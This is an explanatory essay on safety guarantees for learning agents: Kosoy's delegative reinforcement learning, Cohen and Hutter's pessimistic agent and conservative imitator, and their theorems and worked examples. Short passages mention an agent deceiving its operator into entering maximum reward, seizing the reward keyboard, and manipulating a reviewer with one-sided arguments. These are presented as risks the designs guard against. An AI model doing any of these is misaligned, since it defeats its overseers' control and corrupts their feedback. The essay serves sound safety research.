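With *k* = 10, the loss in the example is at most 0.002 per step compared with the best policy that respects the limit. The same kind of ratio limits the harm from a quantilizer. Without a limit, the agent visits the exceptional state 10,000 times as often as the sample does, and the bound rises to 2, which is more than the largest possible loss. In the greenhouse example, the error on the demonstrations is zero, but the robot's first step through the door exceeds every finite *k*.

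## Acting when every plausible model of the demonstrator agrees

Kosoy said "Not quite" because her delegative agent can take an action in a state without having seen the demonstrator take it there. She explained in the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* that the agent only has to be sufficiently confident that the demonstrator could take the action in that state. It can sometimes be confident about a state in which it has never seen the demonstrator, because behaviour in one state can be evidence about behaviour in another.

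### The algorithm step by step

The agent starts with *N* hypotheses and gives each a probability of 1/*N*. The states, actions and rewards are the same in all of them. Each hypothesis pairs a transition rule for the world with a policy for the demonstrator, so the agent can learn about the world from what the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator avoids a tunnel, hypotheses in which the tunnel is dangerous become more probable, without the agent having to go in.

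Designers also choose an interval length *T* and a small threshold η. The algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper then repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each interval of *T* steps, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities.
2. On each step, it looks up the best long-run action under the drawn hypothesis.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis that still has a positive probability. If the demonstrator would never take the action under one of them, the agent queries. Otherwise, it takes the action.
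4. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a query, the demonstrator's action.
5. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η and rescales the rest.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis partway through an interval, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, and it queries when no action passes.

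The random draw in step 1 is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling. It makes the agent try each hypothesis about as often as the hypothesis is likely to be true. Without the check, this exploration would be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that explore enough to approach the best achievable reward in every computable environment, including one that uses Thompson sampling. They prove that such agents eventually try everything, so with probability 1 the agent either gets itself destroyed or loses regular access to any means of destroying itself. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment earns almost the maximum reward forever.

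The check in step 3 tests for danger indirectly, by testing whether the demonstrator could take the action and assuming that the demonstrator takes only safe actions.

### A junction the agent has never seen

A robot shuttles between two junctions in a mine, one in the north and one in the south. At each junction it can go left or right, and a flooded tunnel would destroy it. It considers three hypotheses:

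| | Flooded tunnels | Demonstrator in the north | Demonstrator in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | north right, south left | always left | always right |
| Hypothesis 2 | south left | left or right, equally often | always right |
| Hypothesis 3 | north left, south right | always right | always left |

The robot starts in the north. Neither action passes the check, because the demonstrator would never go left under hypothesis 3 or right under hypothesis 1. The robot therefore queries the demonstrator, who goes left. Going left had probability 1 under hypothesis 1, 1/2 under hypothesis 2 and 0 under hypothesis 3, so the hypotheses' probabilities change from 1/3 each to 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

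The robot now reaches the southern junction, where it has never seen the demonstrator act. The copying rule would require a query, but the demonstrator always goes right at this junction under both remaining hypotheses, so the robot goes right without asking. This is safe whichever hypothesis is true. If the demonstrator had gone right in the north, hypotheses 2 and 3 would have remained. They disagree about the south, so the robot would have had to query there too.

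The robot may also query in a state where it has already seen the demonstrator. Suppose that under hypothesis 2 the right-hand tunnel in the north is the better route. If the robot returns to the north while following hypothesis 2, it tries to go right, but hypothesis 1 still blocks that action, so it queries again. If the demonstrator goes right, hypothesis 1 is false. After *k* answers of "left" and none of "right", hypothesis 2 has a probability of 1/(2ᵏ + 1), which is 11 per cent for *k* = 3 and 6 per cent for *k* = 4. With η = 0.1, the robot discards hypothesis 2 after the fourth answer and never queries again.

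### When the check becomes the copying rule

Kosoy's check permits everything that the copying rule permits. If the demonstrator has taken an action in a state, Bayes' rule has eliminated every hypothesis under which the demonstrator would never take that action there, so no remaining hypothesis can block it.

How much more the check permits depends on how the hypotheses link one state to another. Suppose there are *S* states with two actions each, exactly one of them safe, and the agent has one hypothesis for each of the 2ˢ possible patterns (about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 states). However many states it has asked about, half of the remaining patterns have "left" as the safe action in a new state and half have "right". The agent therefore cannot generalise and has to query once in every state, just as under the copying rule.

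An agent can act in unseen states only because its designers have ruled out most patterns in advance. If the robot in the mine had a fourth hypothesis, under which the demonstrator goes left at both junctions, the first answer would not have ruled it out, and the robot would have had to query again in the south. Kosoy noted that acting in unseen states improves her regret bound, which grows with the number of hypotheses. If the agent needed the exact state to recur, the bound would grow with the number of states instead.

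Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe Kosoy's 2019 agent differently, saying that it takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there before. This contradicts Kosoy's reply to Cohen. The description fits the copying rule, and it fits her algorithm when the hypotheses don't link the states, but the robot's move at the southern junction is a counterexample.

Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, has no check like the one in step 3. Like BoMAI, it queries according to how much it expects to learn and otherwise maximises the reward it expects. They prove similar results about its queries and its reward in the limit, but they don't guarantee that it is safe overall, because a false belief could still lead it to destruction when it acts alone. Mentee also keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about the mentor's policy, so when the mentor avoids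 a place, Mentee updates only its beliefs about the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee queried on about 7 per cent of steps and earned more than its mentor. It also earned more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Its hypotheses about the mentor covered every combination of permitted directions in the 100 cells, or 15¹⁰⁰ policies. If Kosoy's check had used those hypotheses without linking them to the world, it would have been equivalent to the copying rule until the agent began to discard hypotheses.

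### A sane demonstrator

Kosoy calls a demonstrator ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

- It takes only actions that are safe in her sense, so it never gives up long-run value.
- It takes some optimal action with a probability greater than ε. An action counts as optimal here if it is best for every discount factor close enough to 1.

In each hypothesis, the demonstrator must be sane in the world the hypothesis describes. The agent's safety depends only on the first condition. The second is needed for performance, because the agent may not take the best action unless the demonstrator could also take it.

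A demonstrator can be sane without being good at the task. If a demonstrator faces ten slot machines, none of which does lasting harm, choosing one at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always queried the demonstrator would earn the average payout of the ten machines forever, whereas Kosoy's agent can learn to keep playing the best one. As with the copying rule, the first condition applies even to states that the demonstrator would never reach alone.

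### The regret bound

Kosoy's Theorem 1 applies when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. It bounds the agent's regret, averaged over the *N* hypotheses, each taken in turn as the truth:

average regret ≤ *C* × [η*N* + τ/*T* + √((1 − γ)*T* ln *N* / η) + (1 − γ)*T* ln *N* × (1/ε + |*A*|) / η²]

Here *C* is a constant whose value Kosoy does not give, and |*A*| is the number of actions. The quantity τ is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can cost, averaged over the hypotheses. The four terms correspond to different kinds of loss:

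| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| η*N* | The agent may discard the true hypothesis. |
| τ/*T* | A change of plan between intervals can leave the agent badly placed. |
| Square root | The agent follows false hypotheses until the rewards reveal the error. |
| Last term | The demonstrator's answers to queries may be poor actions. |

A second inequality limits the queries. Averaged in the same way, the probability of more than *K* queries is at most

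*C* × [η*N* + ln *N* × (1/ε + |*A*|) / (*K*η)]

The expected number of queries is bounded because every query is informative. Suppose the agent queries because a remaining hypothesis blocks the action it wants to take. The drawn hypothesis and the blocking hypothesis each have a probability of at least η. The demonstrator takes the action with probability greater than ε under the first and never takes it under the second. The answer therefore helps to tell them apart, and the expected information is at least of order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is only ln *N*, so the expected number of queries is at most of order ln *N*/(ηε). With the exact constants from Kosoy's proof, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, the bound for the mine is about 64 queries, though the robot needs at most four.

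Corollary 1 chooses η and *T* to balance the terms. If η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and *T* grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate. Whichever hypothesis is true,

regret < *C* × [*N*⁶ × ln *N* × (1/ε + |*A*|) × (τ + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

As γ approaches 1, the number of queries grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), and the probability that it exceeds a large enough multiple of this tends to 0. Regret here ranges from 0 to 1. Over a planning horizon of *n* = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the total reward lost grows as *n*^(3/4), which is a shrinking share of the total available.

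For the mine, with ε = 0.4, τ = 1 and *C* = 1 for illustration, the bound gives:

| Planning horizon in steps | Bound on regret | Queries, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.92 | 1 |
| 10⁸ | 0.092 | 10 |
| 10¹² | 0.0092 | 100 |

At a horizon of 1,000 steps, the bound is above 1, so it is uninformative. The number of hypotheses matters even more, because the bound grows slightly faster than *N*^1.5. With 100 hypotheses instead of three, it falls below 0.1 only at a horizon of about 4 × 10¹⁷ steps. These figures are upper limits, and the real agent may do far better. Kosoy was "pretty sure" that a bound could instead depend on other measures of complexity, which can stay small even with many hypotheses and states.

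### One agent for each horizon

The limit in Corollary 1, as γ approaches 1, is taken over a series of different agents, each with its own η and *T*, and not over the running time of a single agent. Kosoy notes that the algorithm is therefore not "anytime", meaning that designers have to choose the planning horizon before the agent starts. An agent tuned for a horizon of 10⁴ steps keeps the same threshold, and the risk that comes with it, even if it runs for 10⁸ steps.

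In her reply to Cohen, Kosoy wrote that η should shrink as the horizon grows, so an agent with longer-term plans needs more confidence before it acts. A permanent loss matters more to such an agent, and a few extra queries take up a smaller share of its steps.

### The remaining risk of a trap

The agent can act unsafely only after it has discarded the true hypothesis. Until then, every action that passes the check is safe because the real demonstrator could take it. The demonstrator's answers to queries are safe too.

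Kosoy bounds the probability that the agent ever discards the true hypothesis. The agent's probabilities are genuine posteriors, so when it discards a hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η, the chance that the hypothesis is true is also below η. The agent can discard at most *N* − 1 hypotheses before only the true one is left. Averaged over the hypotheses, the bound is therefore η(*N* − 1).

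This guarantees, with a stated probability, that the agent is safe throughout its lifetime, and Cohen's cosmic-ray argument does not rule out such a guarantee. With three hypotheses and η = 0.001, the probability that the agent acts safely from its first step onwards is at least 99.8 per cent averaged over the hypotheses, and at least 99.4 per cent for any single one. If the assumptions hold, Kosoy was therefore right to describe her agent as safe "not just asymptotically".

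In the mine, bad luck could make the robot discard the true hypothesis. If hypothesis 2 is true, there is a 1/16 chance that the demonstrator's first four answers in the north are all "left". The robot then discards hypothesis 2, but it only misses the better route. A similar error can be fatal when hypothesis 1 is true. Suppose fallen rock blocks the left-hand tunnel half the time under hypothesis 1 but only 10 per cent of the time under hypothesis 2. The robot is following hypothesis 1 and finds the tunnel clear on its first five trips, which has a probability of 1/32. Together with the demonstrator's one answer, these trips reduce the probability of hypothesis 1 to 9.6 per cent. The robot discards it, adopts hypothesis 2 and drives into the flooded tunnel on the right.

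Designers could avoid this by setting η to 0. The robot would then act only when every hypothesis that fits the evidence agreed, and its safety would no longer depend on luck. But the bounds on queries and regret would disappear, because both contain η in a denominator. If the demonstrator always went left in the north, the robot would never completely rule out hypothesis 2. It would keep drawing that hypothesis from time to time and asking again, although each answer would roughly halve the chance of another draw. Kosoy describes the threshold as a way to let the agent take calculated risks.

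### Earlier and later versions

In delegative inverse reinforcement learning, Kosoy's first version from 2017, the agent has to infer the reward as well as the dangers. It queries whenever the expected long-run loss from its best available action is above a threshold. Kosoy models the demonstrator as a soft maximiser, which takes worse actions less often. If an action loses *L* in long-run value, the demonstrator takes it at most e^(−β*L*) times as often as its favourite action, where β measures how rational the demonstrator is.

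For a horizon of 1,000 steps and β = 100, an action that gives up all future value is at most 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times as likely as the demonstrator's favourite action, but one that loses a single step's reward may be 90 per cent as likely. The demonstrator can still fall into a trap, but the chance tends to 0 as the horizon *n* grows, because the theorem requires β to grow faster than *n*^(2/3). The number of queries the agent makes grows as *n*^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 queries for a million steps, compared with about 32 for the 2019 algorithm.

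*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, from October 2017, replaces the soft maximiser with a sane demonstrator. It also deals with what Kosoy calls corrupt states, in which the reward or the demonstrator's advice is no longer reliable. For example, if the agent tricks its operator into entering the maximum reward, the reward no longer measures how well the agent is doing.

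Kosoy's remedy is to treat every corrupt state as an inescapable state with a reward of 0. The agent then has no reason to deceive the operator under any hypothesis in which the result is corrupt. For this to work, the demonstrator must be sane in every uncorrupted state and never move from one into a corrupt state. The agent must also be able to act almost optimally without corruption, and any two hypotheses must assign the same reward whenever the current state is uncorrupted under both. Kosoy acknowledged this was still unrealistic for people, because it assumes the demonstrator can already avoid every catastrophe.

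That assumption is a particular problem if people want the agent's help against a danger they can't stop themselves. If a catastrophe may strike at any step until somebody prevents it, even waiting loses long-run value, so a sane demonstrator would already have to know the best defence. Kosoy wanted her theory to cover such cases, for example an aligned AI that has to block an unaligned one.

Her next version therefore separates dangerous states from safe ones. In dangerous states, a catastrophe may occur with a small probability δ per step, and the demonstrator need not know how to end the danger quickly. It has to be fully sane only once the danger is over. In one of her examples, entering the right code of *n* binary digits ends the danger. The demonstrator types and deletes digits at random, but it recognises the right code once typed and sometimes confirms it. It almost never confirms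 a wrong code, which would cause the catastrophe.

With *n* = 30 digits and δ = 30⁻⁵, or about 4 in 100 million, somebody who knows the code runs a risk of roughly 1 in a million while typing it. The demonstrator alone would need on the order of a billion steps, enough time for dozens of catastrophes. An agent with a limited list of candidate codes can type each one and query before confirming it. In Kosoy's example, where the planning horizon is *n*⁶ steps, the agent's risk is at most of order *n*^(−1/4), while the demonstrator's tends to 1 as *n* grows. The agent's guarantee is weak for a 30-digit code, because 30^(−1/4) is about 0.43 and must still be multiplied by an unknown constant.

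### Objections and Kosoy's replies

Cohen suspected that the 2017 proof covers only ergodic environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. The proof does assume at one point that the agent can reach every state from the starting state, but it doesn't assume that the agent can return. In the two-world example, the agent can reach the trap from the start but can't return, so the environment satisfies the assumption and still contains a trap. Removing unreachable states from the description also changes nothing for the agent, since it could never have entered them.

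The restriction to finitely many states and hypotheses is more serious. Kosoy extended the 2017 result to infinitely many hypotheses, provided they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each hypothesis, regret tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, but no single rate holds for all of them. In her 2019 reply to Cohen, she regarded infinite state spaces and partially observed states as open problems.

A commenter on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* doubted that guarantees stronger than asymptotic optimality are possible in general environments. Kosoy suggested assuming that the demonstrator never strays so far from the best course that getting back would take too long. When someone replied that getting back is usually impossible in the real world, she answered that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences. That is plausible for everyday decisions, but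 the agent's safety depends on the exceptions, and her argument gives no way to recognise them.

The demonstrator also has to know the world well enough never to take an unsafe action. In response, Kosoy proposed judging the demonstrator's actions by its own beliefs instead of by the facts. In a more general framework than Markov decision processes, the guarantee would then be that the agent does as well as possible judged by those beliefs, so the demonstrator would consider building it the best available strategy. Kosoy had already proved a result of this kind for the soft-maximising version, assuming that the agent regards the demonstrator's beliefs as well calibrated. The agent would still share the demonstrator's mistakes, so if the demonstrator is sure that a flooded tunnel is dry, both may drive into it.

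Another researcher asked Kosoy whether the method adds any safety beyond having a person review each of the agent's actions. She agreed that the current version more or less provides the same protection while taking less of the person's time. He also worried that a plan might be too complicated for the demonstrator to see that it is dangerous. She replied that a careful demonstrator would never carry out a plan it didn't understand, so the agent couldn't either. To keep this from being too restrictive, the demonstrator could write down its reasoning before acting, and the agent would have to justify its plans in the same way. She conceded that this would not fully prevent manipulation, because the agent could present every argument for a plan and none against it.

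### When none of the hypotheses is true

The guarantee depends on realizability, which means one of the *N* hypotheses must be exactly right about both the world and the demonstrator. Suppose that both right-hand tunnels in the mine are flooded and that the demonstrator always goes left. None of the robot's three hypotheses describes this. After the demonstrator goes left in the north, hypotheses 1 and 2 remain. Under both, the demonstrator goes right in the south, so the robot enters the flooded tunnel on its second step and is destroyed. A smaller η would not have saved it, because the truth was never among its hypotheses and so could not have been discarded.

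Kosoy regards this as a general problem. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), she said that the real world is far too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe it, yet almost all theoretical research on reinforcement learning assumes that one of them does. She developed infra-Bayesianism to analyse learning without this assumption, called realizability, as she explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). A hypothesis in this theory can leave part of the world's behaviour unspecified, and the agent plans for the worst case among the remaining possibilities. The robot could then hold a hypothesis about the northern junction that assumes nothing about the south.

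Much of Kosoy's later work develops this approach, including a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory that she announced in April 2025. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) report in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that infra-Bayesian agents have better worst-case performance than conventional ones.

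## Assuming the worst: pessimistic agents and conservative imitators

Kosoy's 2019 agent needs a finite list of hypotheses, and it must be able to recognise when a state recurs. Cohen, Hutter and several co-authors have designed agents that use the whole history as the state and can start with infinitely many hypotheses. If the list contains every computable policy, then for almost any action, some hypothesis will rule it out, so an agent that waited for all of them to agree would never act. These agents therefore consider only the hypotheses that are probable enough and assume the worst among them.

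### Why thorough exploration leads to ruin

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still possible from its current position. This is a modest goal, since an agent in a trap meets it once nothing better is possible there. It is still dangerous, because an agent that achieves it eventually tries everything, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove.

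One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test such a possibility, even if it thought success unlikely.

An asymptotically optimal agent must try a plan infinitely often if it has endless opportunities to do so and the true environment offers no near-perfect future. Suppose an agent crosses a busy road with its camera off exactly nine times, although it has endless further opportunities. A second environment could be identical to the true one until the tenth crossing and give the maximum reward forever afterwards. The agent never makes the tenth crossing, so it observes the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it keeps passing up a perfect future, so it is not asymptotically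 optimal there. The same argument works for any finite number of crossings. The condition on the true environment is needed because an agent that already had a near-perfect future would lose nothing by not crossing.

If each crossing destroys the agent with a probability of at least 0.01, its chance of surviving 500 crossings is below 1 per cent and tends to 0 as the crossings continue. The agent can avoid destruction only by losing the opportunity to cross. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world has to lose much of its power before it can no longer destroy itself. For agents that approach the best value only on average over time, such as those using Thompson sampling, the result applies when the share of steps that offer such an opportunity does not shrink to 0.

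A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward may stop exploring. In one example, the first of two actions always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 forever or starts to give 1 at some unknown step. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to the second action giving 0 forever, and has a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, testing the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a test at step 100 gives 0, the probability that the second action will always give 0 is 102/103, and a plan with another test has an expected value of at most 0.455. The agent then takes the first action forever, even if the second would have started to give 1 at step 101.

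Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent Mentee leaves exploration to the demonstrator. BoMAI hands over whole episodes, but Mentee doesn't act in episodes, so it considers stretches of every length. For each length of *m* steps, it calculates how much it would expect to learn if the demonstrator acted throughout a stretch starting now, or one that started up to *m* − 1 steps ago. Including the earlier starting points gives the demonstrator some chance of finishing a course of action that is informative only after many steps. Each combination of length and starting point adds at most 1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)) to the probability that Mentee queries the demonstrator. With *m* starting points, each length adds at most 1/(*m*(*m* + 1)), and these limits sum to 1 over all lengths.

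When Mentee acts alone, it weighs each outcome by its probability, so it may act despite a small doubt. Suppose the household robot again assigns a probability of 0.01 to the cellar stairs being rotten. If a safe trip to the cellar is worth 0.8, a collapse 0 and staying upstairs 0.5, the robot goes down, because the expected value of going down is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79, which is more than 0.5.

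### The pessimistic agent

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's paper on pessimism gives such a doubt full weight. Its designers choose a number β between 0 and 1. On each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds β. These models form the top set.
2. For each possible plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any model in the top set predicts. It picks the plan for which this worst case is best.
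3. It draws one world-model and one model of the demonstrator at random from its beliefs, and calculates what the demonstrator would earn if both were true.
4. It queries if that figure exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random positive number. It also queries if every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

All values are between 0 and 1. If the random number is uniform between 0 and 2, for example, an apparent advantage of 0.3 for the demonstrator leads to a query with probability 0.15.

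| Robot's plan | Value if the stairs are sound | Value if they are rotten | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go down to the cellar | 0.8 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Stay upstairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.95, the top set contains only the model with sound stairs, and the robot goes down just as Mentee would. With β = 0.995, it contains both models and the robot stays upstairs. If the robot assigns a 50 per cent chance to the demonstrator using the cellar, it queries with probability 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.15, or about 7 per cent. If the demonstrator then goes down and the stairs hold, the robot can drop the rotten-stairs model and use the cellar itself. If the demonstrator keeps staying upstairs, the robot lowers its estimate of that chance and queries less and less.

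Planning for the worst could make an agent useless. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which a more extreme method, maximising the worst possible return, did more harm than good. Their agent assumes the worst of several models but averages over chance within each one. They prove that, with probability 1, its expected reward in the limit is at least as high as the demonstrator's and its query probability tends to 0. Pessimism reduces the agent's reward less and less because the predictions of all the models in the top set converge to the truth along the path the agent actually takes. The rewards it receives must stay above some positive number, so that it can eventually rule out a worst case of 0. Neither result bounds how long convergence takes. As in the two-world example, traps make a general bound on regret impossible.

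### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result, the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem, covers the agent's whole lifetime, not only its behavior in the limit. For any event that has not yet happened, such as the agent opening a certain valve, there is a high probability that the agent never causes it for the first time, so that if it ever happens, the demonstrator chose the action that first caused it.

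The proof uses a changed model that is identical to the true world-model except that all rewards are 0 forever once the event has happened. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio *c* of the changed model's probability to the true model's. If the changed model is in the top set, any plan that begins by causing the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of 0, it queries.

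The changed model is certain to be in the top set as long as its posterior exceeds 1 − β, because the models outside the top set have less than 1 − β between them. The agent is therefore safe unless bad luck makes the truth look very improbable. The chance that the posterior of the truth ever falls to 1/*k* of its prior is at most 1/*k*. If the true model has a prior of *w*, this gives

probability of never causing the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*)

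With *w* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.001, a guarantee of 99 per cent requires (1 − β)/0.00001 to be at most 0.01, so β must be at least 0.9999999. The same β covers all events with a *c* of at least 0.001 at once, because only a fall in the posterior probability of the truth can remove the protection.

The theorem's great attraction is that designers don't have to list or describe these events, although they need some idea of how complicated the events are. If each additional bit of a model's description halves its prior, an event that takes ten bits to describe has a *c* of about 0.001. An event that takes 100 bits has a *c* of about 10⁻³⁰, and the same guarantee then requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻³⁴. Cohen and Hutter suggest that designers could raise *w* by letting the demonstrator act for a while at the start. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 would allow 1 − β to be 50 times larger.

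The agent's list must also contain the changed model. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. A program must be able to tell, within similar limits, whether the latest action has caused the event. This matters when harm is delayed. If a chemical spill appears in the agent's records only after the agent has opened a valve, a model in which rewards stop at the spill may come too late to prevent it. The event must then be "the agent takes an action that makes a spill unavoidable", and recognising such an action may take much more computation than recognising a spill.

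Relying on precedent also gives no protection against anything the demonstrator has already done. If the agent still receives rewards after the event, those rewards refute the changed model. So once the demonstrator has opened the valve without ill effect, that model no longer deters the agent from opening it.

### Never doing what the demonstrator would never do

Cohen and Hutter apply the theorem to actions to which the demonstrator's policy gives a probability of 0. The demonstrator never takes such an action, so the agent would have to take it first. The probability that the agent ever does so tends to 0 as β approaches 1, provided that a program within the limits can recognise such actions. They call this corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". It gives almost the same protection as the copying rule, but it also applies when no state recurs. Like the copying rule, it doesn't limit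 how often the agent repeats actions that the demonstrator rarely takes, such as the dangerous shortcut.

Cohen and Hutter asked whether an agent with a β close to 1 would become indistinguishable from its demonstrator, and found a simple example in which it does not. The demonstrator tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the demonstrator averages 0.75. In the long run, the agent must do at least as well as the demonstrator would from the same position, and they show that it must therefore choose heads on more than half of all steps. An observer who compares "fair coin" with "coin slightly biased towards heads" will eventually be 99 per cent sure of the bias, but would probably never become that sure if the demonstrator made all the choices. The observer can detect the agent in this way for every β below 1.

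The example is consistent with the theorem. The observer becoming 99 per cent sure is itself an event without precedent, but the demonstrator can make the choice that causes it, and for β close to 1 probably does. The keypad example had the same structure, with the demonstrator entering the last digit.

The departure is harmless here because heads yields more. Cohen and Hutter want the agent to outperform its demonstrator. They expect it to do so when people overlook patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, which they think happens very often. But the worked example above required a β of 0.9999999, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

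Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose that in one model the reward is the number someone types on a keyboard, and in another it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is true. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set would expect little reward from doing so, because the operators would be dissatisfied. This argument relies on the second model staying in the top set, and they do not claim to have settled the matter.

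### The conservative imitator

An agent that only imitates needs no world model or reward. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda apply the same caution to predicting the demonstrator's behaviour. Their imitator considers a list of possible demonstrator policies and updates their probabilities after every query. It again uses only a top set, which depends on a small number α. A policy belongs to this set if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of all policies at least as probable, including itself. A smaller α includes more policies.

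For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries with the remaining probability. Suppose there are two actions and three policies in the top set:

| | Action A | Action B | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Second policy | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Third policy | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
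| Imitator | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the second policy is the true one, the imitator takes A itself with probability 0.1. It queries the demonstrator with probability 0.4, and the demonstrator then takes A with probability 0.4. The total probability of A is therefore 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.26, compared with 0.4 if the demonstrator acted alone.

As long as the true policy is in the top set, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. If θ is the probability of a query, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. So an imitator of the delivery robot's demonstrator would take the shortcut about as rarely as the demonstrator does. Over many steps the factors 1 + θ multiply, so the probability of a rare event can still grow if the imitator queries often.

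### What the theorems guarantee

Let *w* be the prior of the demonstrator's true policy and |*A*| the number of actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's bounds all depend on the quantity

*s* = |*A*| × (24/*w* + 12)/α³

Their first theorem shows that the expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, over an endless lifetime, is at most *s*. As with BoMAI's bound on the sum of squares, queries may never stop, but their expected share of the first *t* steps is at most the cube root of *s*/*t*.

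The second theorem shows that the true policy stays in the imitator's top set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/*w*. If *w* is one in a million, setting α to 10⁻⁸ makes that probability at least 99 per cent.

Two further theorems describe how closely the imitator follows the demonstrator in that case. The differences between their action probabilities also have a finite expected sum of cubes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the courses of events that the imitator and the demonstrator produce grows at most in proportion to *t*^(2/3), so the divergence per step tends to 0. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and developers of language models also use it to keep a trained model close to the one it started from. Here it would be large if the imitator made something happen that the demonstrator would almost never have caused.

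The last theorem, Preserving Unlikeliness, concerns such events directly. Let *p* be the probability that some bad event happens within *t* steps if the demonstrator chooses every action. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the truth stays in the top set is at most

*t*²*s*/*L*³

where *L* is the natural logarithm of *t*²*s*/(27*p*), minus a much smaller correction. As *p* shrinks to 0, so does the bound. The theorem needs no limit on how bad the event is. Like the copying rule, it requires that an action has the same effect whoever takes it.

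The bound shrinks extremely slowly. In a very easy case, with two actions, two equally likely policies, α = 0.005 and 1,000 steps, *s* is about 10⁹, and the bound stays above 1 unless the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below 1 in 10⁴²⁸⁰⁰. Designers also have to add α/*w*, the chance that the true policy drops out of the top set, which is 1 per cent here. A smaller α reduces that chance, but dividing α by ten multiplies *s* by a thousand.

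Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether it can be improved. They suggest starting with a series of queries, as Cohen and Hutter do for the pessimistic agent. If each answer refutes policies that hold half of the remaining probability, 20 answers can raise the probability of the true policy from one in a million to near certainty, but if each answer refutes only one of a million similar policies, 20 answers barely raise it.

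### A travel agency as a test

In practice the imitator can perform far better than its bounds guarantee. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulate an employee of a luxury travel agency who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The employee says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With four features for each of three clients, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible policies.

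The clients have exact tastes. A client leaves if some other combination of probabilities fits the recommendations so far more than 100 times better than the right combination does. A client who always wants a starred restaurant leaves after a single recommendation without a star.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 steps, or on 1.5 per cent of steps, although on most steps no client needed a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps. For one combination of features, the policies in the top set gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used 0.11. That figure came from a policy about four million times less probable than the best one.

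The theorem on queries guarantees almost nothing at these settings. There are 17 possible actions, counting "no recommendation". If all 531,441 policies start out equally likely, *s* is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum of cubed query probabilities over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway, so even an imitator that queried on every step would satisfy the bound. The theorem on the top set is much more useful, since it puts the chance of the true policy ever dropping out of the set at about 5 in a billion.

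The good result is evidence that the bounds are loose, at least in this example. It is weaker evidence about harder tasks, because every client here wanted something from a short list that the designers had given the imitator, and each answer gave information about four features at once.

### What the designs require

Both agents need realizability. If every policy in the imitator's top set gives an action a probability of at least 0.3, the imitator takes that action without asking at least 30 per cent of the time, even if the real demonstrator would never take it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that a computer model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. They think the imitator would plausibly remain safe if the best available approximation rarely caused the bad event, but they have not proved this.

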